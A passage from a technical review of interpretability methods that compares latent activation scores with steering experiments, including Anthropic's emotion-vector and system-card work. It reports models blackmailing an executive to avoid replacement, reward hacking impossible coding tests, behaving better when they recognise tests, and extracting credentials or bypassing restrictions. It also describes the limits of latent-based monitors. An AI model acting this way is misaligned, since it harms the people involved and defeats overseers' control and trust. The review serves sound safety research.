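The mismatch also limits what the provocative latent can explain. A model pushed towards violent rhetoric will get poor alignment grades whether or not that latent produced its original misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues compared the kinds of misbehaviour that different latents cause, such as illegal recommendations or false statements, and found that no single latent reproduced the mix seen in any of their misaligned models. Vetter and colleagues found that the latents that best induced misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B failed to suppress it across all the fields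 of bad advice.

### How many causes a shortlist can miss

The two lists of 100 are enough to compare averages, but not to draw conclusions about lower-ranked latents. Effects might drop sharply after rank 100 or continue for thousands of ranks. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* ranked latents by association scores, kept the top 50, and drew another 50 at random from roughly ranks 50 to 150. Some of these mixed sets steered better than the original top 100, so useful latents can lie just past the cutoff.

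Suppose an evaluator checks for missed causes by steering with 300 randomly chosen latents from outside her shortlist, and none has an effect. If a proportion p of all the unselected latents had one, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

One percent of two million latents is 20,000. She could have tested 300 latents, found no causes, and still have missed that many, which is 200 times the number of latents on her list.

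| Unselected latents tested, none with an effect | Upper bound on the share with an effect (%) | Latents that could still have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| 60,000 | 0.005 | 100 |

Vetter and colleagues sampled 240 answers for each model they evaluated. At that rate, testing 300 latents at one steering strength takes 72,000 graded answers, and testing 60,000 takes 14.4 million. The bound also assumes that each test reliably detects an effect. If a test detects only half of real effects, the first row's bound doubles to about 40,000 latents. The calculation does not cover latents that have an effect only in combination.

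She can get more from the same 300 tests by sampling where missed causes are most likely. If she samples all 300 latents from ranks 101 to 10,000 and finds no effect, at most about 100 latents in that range could have one. She would still know nothing about the other 1.99 million, and would have to trust that the score ranked them properly.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing did steer with random latents, but they used them to set the typical range of effects for judging the selected latents. Because the random latents define that range, they cannot also show how many random latents have no effect. Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random latents per model in three of their models, drawn from those that had changed most in training. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, steering with these latents produced misaligned answers 0.06 percent of the time on average, so none of the 50 can have reached 5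 percent. By the same formula, up to 6 percent of the latents in that preselected group could still reach 5 percent. The sample provides no evidence about latents outside the group.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. Suppose 20 latents cause a behaviour and a shortlist of 100 includes 15 of them. The score works well as a *filter*, because steering will rule out the other 85 candidates and only the five missing causes are lost. If the score is a *replacement* for steering, nobody tests the shortlist, and an evaluator would wrongly report those 85 latents as causes. A filter can therefore get the sizes of effects badly wrong as long as it keeps most of the causes on the list. A replacement has to estimate each latent's effect accurately, including its sign.

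An evaluator who only wants a way to control the model can tolerate missing many causes, since one good latent may be enough. OpenAI's study serves this purpose well. But an evaluator needs a much more complete search before claiming that she has found what makes a model misbehave, or that suppressing the latents she found will make it safe.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) directly compared filtering with replacement, though they used activation differences rather than gradients. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to give bad financial advice while penalising movement of 20 latents in the direction associated with misalignment. They selected these 20 by using steering to test the 250 latents that had risen most in an earlier misaligned model and the 250 that had fallen most. Without the penalty, 40 percent of the model's answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced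 this to 21 percent. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of answers were then incoherent.

When OpenAI's researchers skipped the steering tests and penalised the 20 latents with the largest activation changes, misalignment fell much less than when they penalised latents chosen through those tests. Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce it. Activation differences could therefore narrow the search, but they were a poor substitute for steering tests.

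Misalignment returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model for longer, even under strong penalties. It disappeared again when they replaced the penalised layer's activations with the original model's at each generated token, so the cause still passed through that layer. They repeated their search and found other latents there that could steer the model towards misalignment. Penalising both sets kept misalignment consistently lower than penalising only the first. The first search may have missed some of these latents, or they may have become causes only after training under the penalty blocked the original route. In the second case, even a complete list of the original model's causes would not have included them.

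## Steering strength and behaviour: emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Attribution gives each component a single score, but a researcher can steer at any strength, and doubling the strength may not double the effect. Predicting effects from the score therefore requires assumptions about how they change with steering strength. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a useful test case in April 2026. Its researchers recorded how active emotion vectors were while Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed and cheated, then steered the model with the same vectors.

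### Three assumptions about dose

Suppose an evaluator steers with three latents, one at a time, and measures the percentage of dishonest answers at each strength:

| Latent | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 11 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 15 | 4 |

The assumption that the response is proportional to the strength holds only for latent A. When it fails, a ranking at one strength may be useless at another. Here the order is C, A, B at strength 1 and B, A, C at strength 4. Latent B does almost nothing until the strength passes a threshold. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) hypothesises that steering works by moving activations from one stable region, or basin, to another. If that is right, such thresholds may be common. A gradient can't reveal a threshold far from the starting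 point, which can lead to errors like those Guo and colleagues found at five times a latent's maximum activation.

An evaluator who uses a score also assumes that the effect has the same direction at every strength. Latent C makes the model more dishonest at strengths 1 and 2 but more honest at strength 4, so testing only the highest strength would give the wrong direction for the weaker ones.

The last assumption is that the tested strength is similar to the latent's natural activity. If B never rises by more than 2 in ordinary use, the 60 percent is a real effect of steering but doesn't explain why the unsteered model is dishonest.

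*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that steering at a uniform strength produces gibberish with some latents and barely affects others. Strengths are also hard to compare between models. When *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) applied similar nominal strengths to nine models, the activity of the target emotion rose by less than 20 units in one model and by more than 7,000 in another. Most of that difference came from how each model's activations are spread out, and little from how strongly it represents emotions.

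### How Anthropic built the vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character experiencing that emotion, and recorded its activations on the stories. Each *emotion vector* is the average activation for one emotion minus the average across all emotions. They then removed from the vectors the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, because those directions had sometimes influenced the measurements.

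The vectors are therefore association scores, but they respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In prompts where a user reports taking Tylenol and only the number of milligrams changes, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose becomes dangerous, and the "calm" vector becomes less active.

Sofroniew and colleagues first compared vector activation with steering on a harmless question, which activities the model prefers. They took 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and asked the model which it preferred in every possible pair. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess ratings. Activation of the "blissful" vector on an activity's description had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's Elo score, and for the "hostile" vector the correlation was −0.74.

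The researchers then steered with 35 of the vectors while the model read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its contests against a rival would win about 77 percent after the first change and 15 percent after the second. Across the 35 vectors, the correlation between the original association and the steering effect was 0.85.

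This component-level correlation is much higher than those Guo and colleagues or Xie and Al-Moubayed found for their association scores. But the 35 vectors aren't 35 independent tests, because similar emotions have similar vectors. The vectors differ mainly in whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. The correlation may mostly reflect that pleasant emotions raise preferences and unpleasant ones lower them, in which case it would be much weaker among the pleasant emotions alone. The researchers also chose the 35 to include both positive and negative associations, which tends to increase a correlation. They used only one steering strength.

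### Blackmail and cheating

The safety results concern two kinds of misbehaviour, one of which is blackmail. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a scenario in which Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from company emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The experiment used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, which resorted to blackmail 22 percent of the time across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does so.

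In the transcript that Anthropic presents, the "desperate" vector first activates on other people's desperate emails, such as the executive's plea to a colleague to keep quiet. It activates again as the model writes its own response, and spikes when the model reasons that it has only seven minutes left and decides on blackmail. Activation returns to normal when the model goes back to routine emails.

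In the second set of tasks, the model must write code to meet requirements that no honest solution can satisfy, such as summing a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model can still pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In Anthropic's example, all the test lists share a mathematical property that allows a shortcut. Activation of the "desperate" vector starts low, rises after each failed attempt, spikes when the model considers the shortcut, and falls once the tests pass.

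Steering with these and other vectors had the following effects:

| Vector | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | Increased | More blackmail and more reward hacking |
| Calm | Increased | Less blackmail and less reward hacking |
| Calm | Decreased | More reward hacking, with emotional outbursts; extreme responses in the blackmail scenarios |
| Angry | Moderately increased | More blackmail |
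| Angry | Strongly increased | The model revealed the affair to the whole company |
| Nervous | Decreased | More blackmail |

Steering with the anger vector raised the blackmail rate at first but lowered it at high strength, where the model exposed the affair instead of using it as a threat, and so lost its leverage. Exposing the affair is arguably as harmful as threatening to, so an evaluator who counted only blackmail would wrongly conclude that strong anger protects against misbehaviour.

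### What steering added to the activity records

Records of the "desperate" vector's activity can't establish that it contributed to the blackmail, because an approaching deadline could cause both the activity and the blackmail. The vector's activity also rises when the model reads about someone else's desperation, so it isn't specific to the model's own situation.

Steering with the vector changed how often the model misbehaved, which rules out the explanation that the vector only accompanies the behaviour. Lowering "nervous" increased blackmail, so this vector seems to restrain it. A search for vectors that become more active during misbehaviour could easily miss this effect.

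Lowering the "calm" vector and raising the "desperate" vector increased cheating by the same amount. Lowering "calm" also produced outbursts in capital letters, while raising "desperate" sometimes produced cheating with composed, methodical reasoning, which a monitor that reads only the model's text could miss. Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors for spikes, and has since used emotion vectors in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. A vector that reliably rises before misbehaviour is useful for monitoring even if it doesn't cause the misbehaviour.

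The steering results still don't establish how much of the original 22 percent is due to desperation, because the steering may not have resembled what happens naturally. Sofroniew and colleagues express steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the model's activations, so the two can be compared directly. An activation's natural component along a vector is its length times its cosine similarity with that vector. If the similarity with "desperate" were 0.02 in a routine email and 0.10 at the height of the crisis, the natural rise would be 0.08 of the activation's length. Steering at 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, would be about six times as large. That experiment also added the vector at several layers, and these additions probably accumulate.

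Anthropic's summary describes the "desperate" vector's natural activity in the blackmail scenario only as rising, spiking and returning to normal, which isn't enough detail to compare it with the steering strength. A more direct test of whether this activity causes blackmail would hold the vector at its routine level throughout the scenario and measure how often the model still blackmails.

### The same experiment with random directions

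Any sufficiently large push can disrupt a model, so an evaluator needs to know what a push of the same size in an arbitrary direction would do. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes this control in a similar experiment on Gemma 3 12B. The author built one "desperate versus calm" direction from 20 pairs of sentences and also checked whether the steered model still wrote coherent text:

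| Steering | Blackmail (%) | Coherent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, double strength | 0 | 73 |
| Calm | 13 | 100 |
| None | 67 | 100 |
| Desperate | 80 | 80 |
| Desperate, double strength | 0 | 7 |
| Four random directions, double strength | 0 | 0 |

Steering with the desperation vector raises the blackmail rate at the lower strength, but at double that strength the rate falls to zero because the model writes gibberish. The reversal that Anthropic found for anger is not simply the result of such a breakdown.

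The calming effect is more convincing. At double strength, counting every incoherent answer as blackmail would raise the rate to only 27 percent, and steering in random directions by the same amount made the model's output completely incoherent. At the lower strength, the percentages imply only about 15 runs per condition, but the fall from 67 to 13 percent is still too large to attribute to chance. The rise from 67 to 80 percent is a difference of about two runs, which could be chance. The author tested no random directions at the lower strength, where the results are cleanest.

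The same author also trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether it was about to blackmail. By the end of the model's reasoning, the probe predicted this with an AUROC of 0.74. Steering against a direction derived from the same contrast reduced blackmail from 67 percent to between 53 and 60 percent, which is within the noise. Removing the direction from all 48 layers brought blackmail to zero, but only because the model wrote gibberish.

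This direction and the one for desperation have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so the part of the desperation direction perpendicular to this one has a length of √(1 − 0.75²), or about 0.66 of the whole. That is larger than the remaining "25%" that the author suggests may contain the emotional part that matters. The author also steered with the two directions at different layers and on different scales, so the experiment can't show which difference is responsible.

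### A label that fits only one strength

Researchers often check whether a latent's name fits by steering with it at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this test is one cell of a larger grid, which varies the strength and compares a single latent with several latents together and with random directions.

In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, one latent is most active on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The obvious label is an AI's disclaimer about itself. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with it on questions about the model's identity, and compared it with a latent labelled as humans creating art, which they tested for philosophical vocabulary:

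| Answers containing (%) | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers, steering the disclaimer latent | 3 | 73 | 88 | 34 | 0 |
| Philosophical vocabulary, steering the art latent | 0 | 10 | 50 | 99 | 92 |

The art latent behaves roughly as one would expect from a score. Amplifying the disclaimer latent, however, *reduces* disclaimers, and at +500 the model instead describes itself as deep in contemplation. The disclaimer label is accurate near the latent's usual activity but misleading elsewhere.

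But much of the contemplative text was repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 had intact wording by the researchers' measure, compared with 89 without steering. The evidence from Gemma-2-2B is cleaner, because about 89 percent of answers stayed intact when a similar latent was suppressed. Suppressing it reduced disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent and raised the use of a collective "we" from 6 to 100 percent of answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 latents in Qwen for such switches and confirmed no others, but Qwen's text breaks down at the strengths where switches might appear, so we can't tell from the screen how common they are.

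The breakdown was hard to detect. Researchers commonly use automatic checks for repeated words and very short answers. In one setting, these checks flagged no answers even though the variety of vocabulary had fallen to 35 percent of normal. Researchers who rely on such checks can mistake damaged text for a change in behaviour.

### Three latents that can replace one another

Testing latents one at a time can also miss a shared role. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three latents in Qwen, for philosophy of mind, disclaimers, and wonder at the cosmos. With any one suppressed at a strength of 500, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, the text stopped making sense, though it sometimes kept its structure, as in a soup recipe that listed "Tomato Vc. 100+" as an ingredient. They conclude that the latents are individually replaceable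 but jointly necessary for meaningful text.

Suppressing three latents is also a bigger push than suppressing one. The length of the sum of three unit vectors depends on the cosine similarities between them, which are −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11 here:

√(3 + 2 × (−0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)) ≈ 1.91

A joint strength of 500 is therefore a push of about 955, and the fair comparison is with one latent, or one random direction, at about 1,000. The table shows how often each push of roughly this size produced placeholder text:

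| Direction | Answers with placeholder text | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| The three latents together | 7 of 72 | 9.7 |
| The philosophy latent alone | 1 of 90 | 1.1 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 | 0.25 |
| Five other sets of three latents | 0 of 360 | 0 |

The three latents clearly have an effect that random directions don't. "Jointly necessary" is a strong description, though, since more than 90 percent of the answers had no placeholder text. The five other sets of latents also damaged the output, making 8 to 54 percent of answers loop or otherwise degenerate, compared with 4 percent for the original three. The experiment shows that this combination causes an unusual kind of damage, but not that the model depends on it more than on other combinations.

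The finding held only partly on Llama-3.1-8B. Suppressing three latents broke 5 of 24 answers to ordinary tasks (21 percent), while suppressing one latent with a push of the same size broke 3 of 24 (12.5 percent). Most of the joint effect in this test may come from the size of the push. When the researchers amplified the latents instead, the three together reduced the variety of vocabulary more than one latent with an equal push.

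The effect of random directions varied across these experiments. They destroyed Gemma 3 12B's output in the blackmail test, reduced the variety of Qwen's vocabulary by about a third, and left Llama's output nearly intact. An evaluator therefore can't rely on another study's random-direction control. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) implements this control well by matching the length of its random directions to that of the tested vector at each dose.

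A steering vector of fixed length can be stronger relative to the activations in one part of a text than in another. In Qwen, activations have an average length of 1,577 over the prompt but about 840 over the answer, so a steering vector of length 1,000 is 63 percent of the average over the prompt and 119 percent over the answer.

### Predicting the strength needed and the side effects

Finding the right strength for every latent takes many steered runs. Two studies from 2026 tried to predict steering's effects from measurements taken without steering.

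Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, predicted how strongly one must amplify a latent to raise a model's refusals of safety-related prompts by ten percentage points. Their main predictor is the latent's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours, which measures how crowded its direction is. Steering along one direction also moves the activations along similar ones, so a latent surrounded by others that promote refusal should need less steering.

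Crowded latents generally needed less steering strength. The rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.55 for 73 latents in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, between −0.29 and −0.51 in most of the tests on Gemma-2-2B, and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. It was close to zero among the latents in Qwen3-8B that responded to steering. Geometry also separated easily steered latents from harder ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.82.

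The predictions were much worse in cross-validation, which tests a formula on latents left out when fitting it. R² for the required strength was at most 0.07 and sometimes negative, meaning the formula did worse than predicting the average for every latent. Khan and colleagues partly blame their coarse grid of strengths, since most latents in one test needed a strength of exactly 2, 3 or 5. Geometry may help researchers decide which latents to try first, but they can't use it to set the strength.

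The method also relies partly on intervention. Khan and colleagues had first selected latents that were more active on the safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then discarded those that did not change the model's output when held at a fixed value. They have not shown that geometry works without this test.

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) predicted two side effects of steering for 300 latents in each of four models. *Stability* is how consistently steering pushes the logits in the same direction across texts. *Collateral* is how many latents in a later layer change noticeably. The predictors included crowding, how often other latents are active at the same time, and how directly the latent affects the logits.

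Duan then ranked latents not used to fit the formula, and steered with the best and worst on new text. The table's first two columns are cross-validated rank correlations between predictions and measurements. The last two compare latents predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy. In these columns, stability ignores sign, and collateral is divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

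| Model | Prediction of stability | Prediction of collateral | Stability, clean vs messy | Collateral, clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 vs 0.54 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 vs 0.80 | 0.68 vs 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17 vs 0.21 | 0.43 vs 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22 vs 0.21 | 0.21 vs 0.28 |

The correlations are fairly good, but the benefit of screening varied by model. Screening significantly improved both stability and collateral in GPT-2, only stability in Pythia, and only collateral in Gemma and Llama, though the improvement in Gemma was tiny. The best single predictor also differed between models, so an evaluator would have to steer with a few hundred latents in their own model to fit the formula before using it on the remaining latents.

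Duan's steering was also very weak. In Llama, the total change across the logits had a norm of about 12.8, which is a typical change of 0.04 for each of roughly 128,000 possible tokens and would rarely alter an answer. Duan varied the strength only in GPT-2, where the advantage on collateral weakened when the strength doubled. We therefore don't know whether the predictions hold at strengths that change behaviour, and we can't tell from a count of shifted latents whether the model has become worse at maths or more likely to deceive.

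Khan and colleagues found that crowded latents need less steering, and Duan found that, in GPT-2, crowded latents disturb more of the other latents. If both findings hold in the same model, an evaluator who picks the latents that are easiest to steer will tend to pick those with the widest side effects. Khan and colleagues left side effects to later work, so nobody has yet tested this on the refusal latents.

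## Internal evidence in assessments of new models: Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview

Developers often release a new model with a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include evidence from latents and steering, and the card for Claude Mythos Preview, published seven months later, relies on such evidence much more heavily. In both cards, the researchers base some claims on internal activity alone and test others by intervention.

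### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognised the tests?

In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. It is a problem because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

Anthropic's researchers first looked for latents that had become more active during the later stages of training by comparing an early snapshot of the model with the final one on several sets of prompts. One set had 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. The latent whose activity rose most on these prompts activates on fake or suspicious content. The researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the rise couldn't simply reflect the model's remarks about being tested.

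They then steered against 14 directions to see whether those directions affected behaviour. Four were latents that had risen in training, and six were latents with related meanings, such as living in a simulation. The other four were differences between activations on paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

| Test | Prompts | Unsteered model mentions a test (%) | Misaligned, unsteered (%) | Misaligned, steered against awareness (%) | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
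|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 100 | Over 80 | 0 | 0 to 9, depending on the direction | About 11 |
| Research sabotage | 50 | 100 | 0 | Up to a few | Over 40 |
| Financial crimes | – | 10 | 0 | 0 | – |

Steering with ten random latents at the same strength produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots. If each latent was tried on all 100 prompts, the control had about 1,000 runs, so steering strength alone is unlikely to explain the 8 or 9 percent rate for the most effective directions. The control is less suitable for the four paired-prompt directions because the researchers didn't scale those to the same length.

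The research sabotage result is a good sign for the model. It mentioned a test every time, so if awareness were the main thing preventing sabotage, suppressing that awareness should have had a large effect. But the model took a misaligned action on only one or a few of the 50 prompts. The researchers also ran longer simulated conversations on 50 prompts, where suppressing some of the directions made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions. The strongest of these effects were clearly larger than those of random latents.

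Steering might also have damaged the model's judgement more generally. In one honeypot, the steered model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have degraded its reasoning.

### A latent that rose and a latent that matters

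The "fake or suspicious content" latent rose during training, and suppressing it increased misbehaviour. Anthropic concludes that the rise is probably partly responsible for the model's better behaviour on these tests. This is plausible, but the two results don't show how much of the improvement the rise explains because, as with the "desperate" vector, steering may have moved the latent much further than it moves naturally. A direct test would be to return the latent in the final model to its level early in training and count the misaligned actions.

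The researchers checked whether the latents' natural activity predicted behaviour. They sampled ten answers to each honeypot from the earlier snapshot, which still sometimes misbehaved. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the four latents whose activity had risen distinguished aligned answers from misaligned ones only weakly, though better than chance, so their activity explains little of why the model misbehaved in some answers and not others.

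Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an attempt to explain changes in the model's behaviour during training by comparing the change in each latent's activity with the effect of steering with it. The researchers had difficulty finding a clear correlation. The effects of individual latents also often changed during training, so a latent that restrains the final model may have had a different effect on an earlier version. Vetter and colleagues had similarly found that a latent's rank by activation change didn't correlate with how effective it was for steering.

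Searching the training data sometimes worked better. The researchers looked for key phrases or commands from an unwanted behaviour and found examples that had directly reinforced it.

### Flagging transcripts during training

Mythos Preview was a more capable model, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. Early versions occasionally took reckless actions to finish a task, and Anthropic's researchers used latents to search for such behaviour during training.

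They first chose latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. They periodically sampled training transcripts and recorded each latent's highest activation on each one. They flagged a transcript if that maximum reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

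In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent activated while the model searched the computer for its scoring criteria. In another, latents for snooping and bypassing security activated as the model got around a restriction on running commands. In a third, a latent for guilt activated when the model emptied files because a bug had left it without a tool to delete them. This workaround was valid, but the researchers worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions.

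These latents can be useful flags even if none of them causes the behaviour. Suppose 50 of 100,000 transcripts contain a serious problem, and a latent flags 1,000 transcripts, including 30 of the 50. A reviewer who read only the flagged transcripts would find a problem in 3 percent of them, 60 times the rate of 0.05 percent across all transcripts.

It also misses 20 of the 50 problems. As with a shortlist of latents, only a random sample of the unflagged transcripts could reveal these misses, and the sample would need to be very large because only about one in 5,000 of those transcripts contains a problem.

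The number of latents also affects how many ordinary transcripts are flagged. A 99th-percentile threshold flags about 1 percent of ordinary transcripts for each latent. With 50 latents that fire independently, about 39 percent of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would get at least one flag, so the later filtering is essential.

### Pleasant emotions and destructive actions

The researchers also wanted to know what made the model take destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody had asked it to delete. Anthropic collected real examples from its employees' coding sessions, cut each transcript just before the destructive action, and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there many times. The researchers then steered it with latents, with emotion vectors built as they were for Sonnet 4.5, and with vectors for personality traits. Three groups of vectors had reliable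 effects:

| Vectors | Thinking before acting, when amplified | Destructive actions, when amplified | Natural activity before a destructive action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More | Higher |
| Unpleasant emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer | Lower |
| Careful traits, such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" | More | Fewer | Lower |

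Anthropic's researchers found the emotional effects somewhat unexpected. They suspect that pleasant emotions push the model to act at once, while unpleasant ones make it think first, which gives it a chance to notice the risk.

The last column compares activity without steering just before destructive actions with activity just before harmless pauses for thought in similar transcripts. Activity and steering pointed in the same direction for all three groups. This supports the causal explanation, but it doesn't validate activity as a substitute for steering. All three would match by chance one time in eight, and the researchers compared natural activity only for groups that steering had already shown to matter. A fair test would also include the candidates that had no reliable effect when steered, because a search by activity alone could wrongly select them.

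The effect is also the opposite of that in Sonnet 4.5, where amplifying "calm" reduced blackmail and reward hacking. An evaluator who relied on that result and amplified "peaceful" to make Mythos Preview safer would probably have caused more destructive actions. The two studies used different models and different behaviours, so we can't tell which difference reversed the effect. Even in Mythos Preview, unpleasant emotions didn't always go with caution. As in Sonnet 4.5, activity for desperation rose with repeated failures until the model cheated.

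### When more of a latent means less of the behaviour

Activity and steering results differed most clearly for latents for forbidden or dangerous actions. Anthropic's researchers found that strongly amplifying these latents often made the model misbehave less, at strengths well below those that made its text incoherent. An evaluator would expect the reverse, because the latents are often active when the model does something it shouldn't.

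In the main example, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model explained that it didn't have the necessary credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A latent for unsafe and risky code was active at intervals throughout the session and peaked when the model proposed the tools for reading that memory.

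The researchers replayed this situation while steering with the latent. Suppressing it made the model search for credentials less often, because the model didn't consider looking in memory and tried ordinary methods instead. Amplifying it moderately also made the search less frequent, but the model called the task unsafe and refused. The effect was therefore non-monotonic, with the search most common near the latent's natural level.

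In other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour, while stronger amplification reduced it by causing refusals. Anthropic calls this a *dual role*, meaning that the latent represents both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. On this explanation, a small increase makes the action more salient to the model, and a large one makes refusal more likely.

As supporting evidence, the researchers note that the ten emotion vectors most similar to this latent are all unpleasant and intense, including "hateful" and "disgusted". But the highest cosine similarity is only 0.13, so even the closest emotion vector accounts for less than 2 percent (0.13²) of the latent's squared length. The refusals are better evidence, because the model explicitly describes the task as unsafe. A comparison with random directions of equal strength would show how many of those refusals depend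 on the latent's meaning, but Anthropic describes such controls only for its tests of evaluation awareness.

A response of this shape can defeat most simple measures of a latent's effect, as these invented numbers show:

| Steering strength | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model searches for credentials (%) | 20 | 60 | 20 |

If the curve is smooth and peaks at zero, its slope there is zero, so gradient attribution predicts no effect. Subtracting the result at −1 from the result at +1 also gives zero, even though a push in either direction prevents two thirds of the searches. Anthropic used this kind of subtraction to measure how emotions affect destructive actions, so that analysis could have missed latents with a dual role.

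Suppressing the latent did reduce the behaviour it accompanied, so this isn't quite the surrogate paradox. The latent's activity would have been a reasonable guide to the effect of suppressing it, but a bad one for amplifying it.

### Turning activations into text

A latent's label is usually a few words long and may not fit the situation. Anthropic also trained a model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains the method.

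A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations at one token and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the original activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, measured as

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

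A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score doesn't depend on whether the descriptions are true, and they often contain invented details. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, as were claims that recurred at several nearby tokens.

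Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading it, but they can't directly check whether a model believes it is being tested. Using Claude Opus 4.6, the team therefore changed things that should affect that belief and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation.

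They first compared tests with real use. They detected evaluation awareness in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned a test. They detected it in only 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Next, they steered the model towards and away from evaluation awareness, and the measured awareness rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven.

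These checks support using the descriptions to compare sets of transcripts, though the steering check is partly circular. Steering adds a direction for "this is a test" to the activations, so a verbalizer that can decode that direction will describe it whether or not the model normally uses it to recognise tests. The rewritten prompts avoid this problem because they change only the model's input text.

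The absolute rates are much less informative because they depend on the number of tokens examined. If 0.1 percent of descriptions mention an evaluation by mistake, and each transcript has 50 descriptions, about 5 percent of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) will count as aware by mistake. The method can also miss real awareness. In a blackmail scenario, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

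### From a description to a cause

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test whether the content of a description affects behaviour. In one experiment, a hidden instruction told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and a user then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of one token so that even numbers earned a penalty, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while steering with a random direction had less effect. This result is good evidence that the described belief influenced the answer, at least in this simple setting.

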